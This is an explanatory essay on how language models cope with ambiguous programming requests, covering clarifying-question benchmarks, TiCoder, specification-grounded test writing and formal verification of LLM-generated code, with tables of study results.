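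Asking a clarifying question requires noticing that the task is ambiguous. Orchid, the benchmark of ambiguous wordings by Yang and colleagues, also tested this by giving five models clear and ambiguous versions of the same tasks and asking whether each version was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 flagged between 94% and 100% of the ambiguous versions, depending on the type of ambiguity and the set of tasks. But only about half of the versions it flagged were ambiguous. Flagging every version would have done as well, because each comparison contained equal numbers of clear and ambiguous versions.

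The highest precision (the share of flags that were right) in the study was 58.5%, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 1.4. The models may have been a little better than this, because some of the "clear" descriptions may have been unclear, like the HumanEval exercise that leaves the empty-list case undefined.

A flag is also of little use unless the model can point to the problem. On one set of grammatically ambiguous tasks, Claude 3.5 noticed an ambiguity but did not locate it in 73% of cases, and offered workable interpretations in 17%. The models tested are old, and newer ones probably do better, but the study shows why the number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of its skill. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of clarifying questions, penalises redundant ones on the grounds that one precise question helps a user more than ten vague ones.

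A program called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for an input on which they disagree, and asks the user, rather than the model, whether a particular output is right. In the running example, it would skip [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6], on which the order-keeping and sorting programs agree, and ask about a list like [3, 1, 3]. According to Lahiri, who helped develop TiCoder, 15 professional developers in a study judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with it and 40% without it. The outputs that the user approves also become tests.

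TiCoder can find an ambiguity only if its candidate programs differ on it. In *DevIntent*'s case-swapping exercise, all ten programs left "1234" unchanged when the author wanted "4321". If TiCoder's candidates had all done the same, it would not have asked the user about this case.

### What current agents gain from asking

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on larger work. Its 100 tasks were built from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least 4,000 US dollars. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a second model, which played the client and had the complete requirements. A third model checked each of the client's replies before the agent saw it. Once the agent decided it knew enough, it had to write the software without further help, and a task counted as solved only if the software passed every acceptance test.

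| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request and project files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus answers to its own questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions let GPT-5.6 Luna solve 43 tasks it had otherwise failed. Its score was another 26 points higher with the complete text, presumably because it had not asked the right questions or had misunderstood some answers. It failed the remaining 25 tasks even with the complete text. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models, solved 67% after asking questions.

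The 6% partly reflects how much the tests depend on details that nobody could guess, such as the command that starts the software, so it overstates how much a vague request hurts an ordinary user. The agents also had instructions to ask about such details, and the simulated client always had an answer, whereas a real client may never have considered the question.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the agents had understood the answers. They had a copy of each agent, with the same conversation history, explain the requirements without writing any code. When the explanation of a requirement was right, the software met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 34% to 68% when the explanation was wrong. Even for requirements the client had fully disclosed, 3% to 6% of the explanations were wrong. Asking an agent to explain what it is about to build is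 therefore a useful check, though 6% to 8% of all requirements had faulty code despite a correct explanation.

### Tests written from a fuller specification

Answers to clarifying questions help most if they reach whoever writes the tests. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured this on eight small Python tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs from short requests. Judged by a hand-written test suite that no model saw, 30 were faulty, mostly because they mishandled invalid or unusual inputs. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for the programs under several conditions.

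| What the test writer received | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, with instructions to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The request, with instructions to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |
| The same list without the rules about invalid inputs | 6 |

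Most of the difference came from the content of the rules rather than their format. After one round of repair guided by the failing tests, 100% of the programs were correct when the tests were written from the full list, compared with 60% when the tests only aimed at edge cases.

The last row shows the effect of an incomplete specification. Without the rules about invalid inputs, 24 of the 30 faulty programs pass every test, and their user sees the same passing result as before. Haeri and Ghelichi describe the loss as graceful because every remaining test was still accurate and nothing "breaks silently", but the loss is silent for the person who reads the result.

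When the researchers added a rule that treated the bug as correct behavior, the tests still caught all 30 programs because the correct rule remained in the list. However, 15 of the 87 tests now had the wrong expected answer, so they would fail correct programs.

Test writers who weren't given the rules also made up rules of their own. In one task, a function converts a positive number to the letters of a spreadsheet column. All three attempts to write edge-case tests included the input 0 and expected an error, although the specification covers only positive numbers and the reference solution returns an empty string. On three tasks of this kind, tests written from the request alone rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the rules never did. However, tests written strictly from rules don't check anything the rules leave out, so a behavior needs a written rule to be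 tested.

The researchers chose tasks whose short requests omit rules, and they wrote both the rules and the judging suite, so the 100% is a best case. But the advantage was no smaller on code they had not written, taken from two public libraries. Tests written from the rules caught 90% of the bugs there, and edge-case tests caught 40%. On eight tasks that were hard only because of their algorithms, the models made no mistakes that either kind of test could catch.

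### What a proof covers

Tests written from good rules still try only some inputs. A *formal specification* expresses the rules in logic, and a *verifier* is a program that checks a proof that the code obeys them on every input. For the running example, let L be the list as the user supplied it and R the result. A short formal specification has two lines:

- for every value x, x is in R if and only if x is in L
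- for all positions i < j in R, R[i] ≠ R[j]

To prove that the order-keeping program meets the specification, we need a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the program's loop. Here the invariant is that the result contains exactly the values seen so far, each once.

Before the loop starts, the program has processed nothing and the result is empty, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds before the program processes an item. If the item is already in the result, the program skips it, and the result still contains exactly the values processed. If not, the program adds it, and it appears once. Either way, the invariant still holds. After the last item, the values processed are all the values in L, and both lines of the specification follow.

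The proof doesn't depend on a particular list or length, so it covers every list, including those too long to test. It doesn't assume a uniformity or regularity hypothesis, and a program can't satisfy it by using a larger lookup table. The same proof fails for the adjacent-only program, because an item that differs from its neighbour may already be in the result.

A machine-checked proof therefore shows that the program satisfies the formal statement, provided the verifier works and the inputs meet the proof's assumptions. Whether the program does what was intended still depends on what the statement requires. The table compares the two-line specification with a version that adds a third line requiring R to be in ascending order.

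| Program | Two lines | Two lines and ascending order |
|---|---|---|
| Order-keeping | proof exists | wrong on [3, 1, 3] |
| Sorting | proof exists | proof exists |
| List-wiping | proof exists | proof exists |
| Adjacent-only | wrong on [3, 1, 3] | wrong on [3, 1, 3] |
| Lookup | wrong on [3, 1, 3] | wrong on [3, 1, 3] |

Like "Return the unique elements in a list", the two lines don't specify an order, so a program could be proven to satisfy them and still return the wrong list for a user who wanted ascending order. Neither the task text nor the two lines forbid emptying the user's list, as the list-wiping program does. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* points out that the task text can't reveal such gaps. If the text had contained the missing requirement, the formal specification would probably contain it too.

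### Testing the formal statement

A formal specification can also be weaker than the text it came from. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats, and expert reviewers rated it as strong. But it didn't require the result to include every common element, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The running example would have the same weakness if its first line had "only if" instead of "if and only if".

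Examples of right answers can expose this. The specification should accept each right answer and reject copies of it that someone has deliberately spoiled. The share of spoiled answers that it rejects measures how much it demands. For the right answer [-2, 4, 6] to [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]:

| Spoiled answer | With "only if" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [-2, 4], one value missing | accepted | rejected |
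| [-2, 4, 4, 6], one value repeated | rejected | rejected |
| [-2, 4, 6, 7], one value added | rejected | rejected |
| [6, 4, -2], order reversed | accepted | accepted |

For the reversed answer, as for a surviving mutant, someone has to ask the requester whether the specification is too weak or the order doesn't matter.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, used tests in a similar way for 110 small programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote the formal specifications and the hints the proofs needed. The verifier then checked each program against its specification, and separately checked that the expected test results followed from the specification alone.

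One program searches a list for a value and returns a position where it occurs, or −1 if it is absent. In one attempt, the model's specification allowed results such as −5, and the tests caught the error. In another, the specification required the first position, which the code happens to return but the description doesn't ask for. The verifier accepted the program under both specifications. The ordinary tests also passed under the second, and only a test that was supposed to fail showed that it was too strict. The second specification has the same flaw as a test that enforces pytest's unstated 42-character limit.

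The models eventually produced a verified solution for 98.2% of the programs, and 106 of the 110 specifications were logically equivalent to expert-written ones. The programs were small, correct and accompanied by clear descriptions, so this is close to the best case for the method.

Tests of a specification have the same limits as tests of a program. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, give the example "Only students can be enrolled in courses". GPT-5 wrote one example that should satisfy the rule, in which a student is enrolled, and one that should violate it, in which a professor who is not a student is enrolled. The specification "no professor is enrolled in a course" handles both examples correctly, but it is wrong because a professor can also be a student in their model. This was the most common mistake among their own students.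 An example in which someone who is both a professor and a student is enrolled would have exposed the mistake.

The danger is greater when the program may be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect human-written C programs for competition problems. They gave three models, with reasoning modes switched off, the problem text and a program, and had them write a formal specification without telling them whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should make verification fail for an incorrect program, but some incorrect programs passed. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from the published counts.

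| Model that wrote the specification | Correct programs verified | Incorrect programs verified | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 1.6 |

A proof that a program meets GPT-5.4-mini's specification is therefore weak evidence that the program solves the problem, although the proof is valid for that specification. The researchers ran the specifications on up to 40 test cases per program to find out what had gone wrong. For all three models, more specifications copied the program's mistake than were merely too weak. The researchers could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs, though many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex for their method to judge.

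Hiding the code from the model would prevent it from copying the mistake, as it does for tests. But the code also helps the model write a specification that the verifier can handle. When the models received only the problem text and the function's name and inputs, the verifier proved 9% of the correct programs, compared with 18% when the models also had the code.
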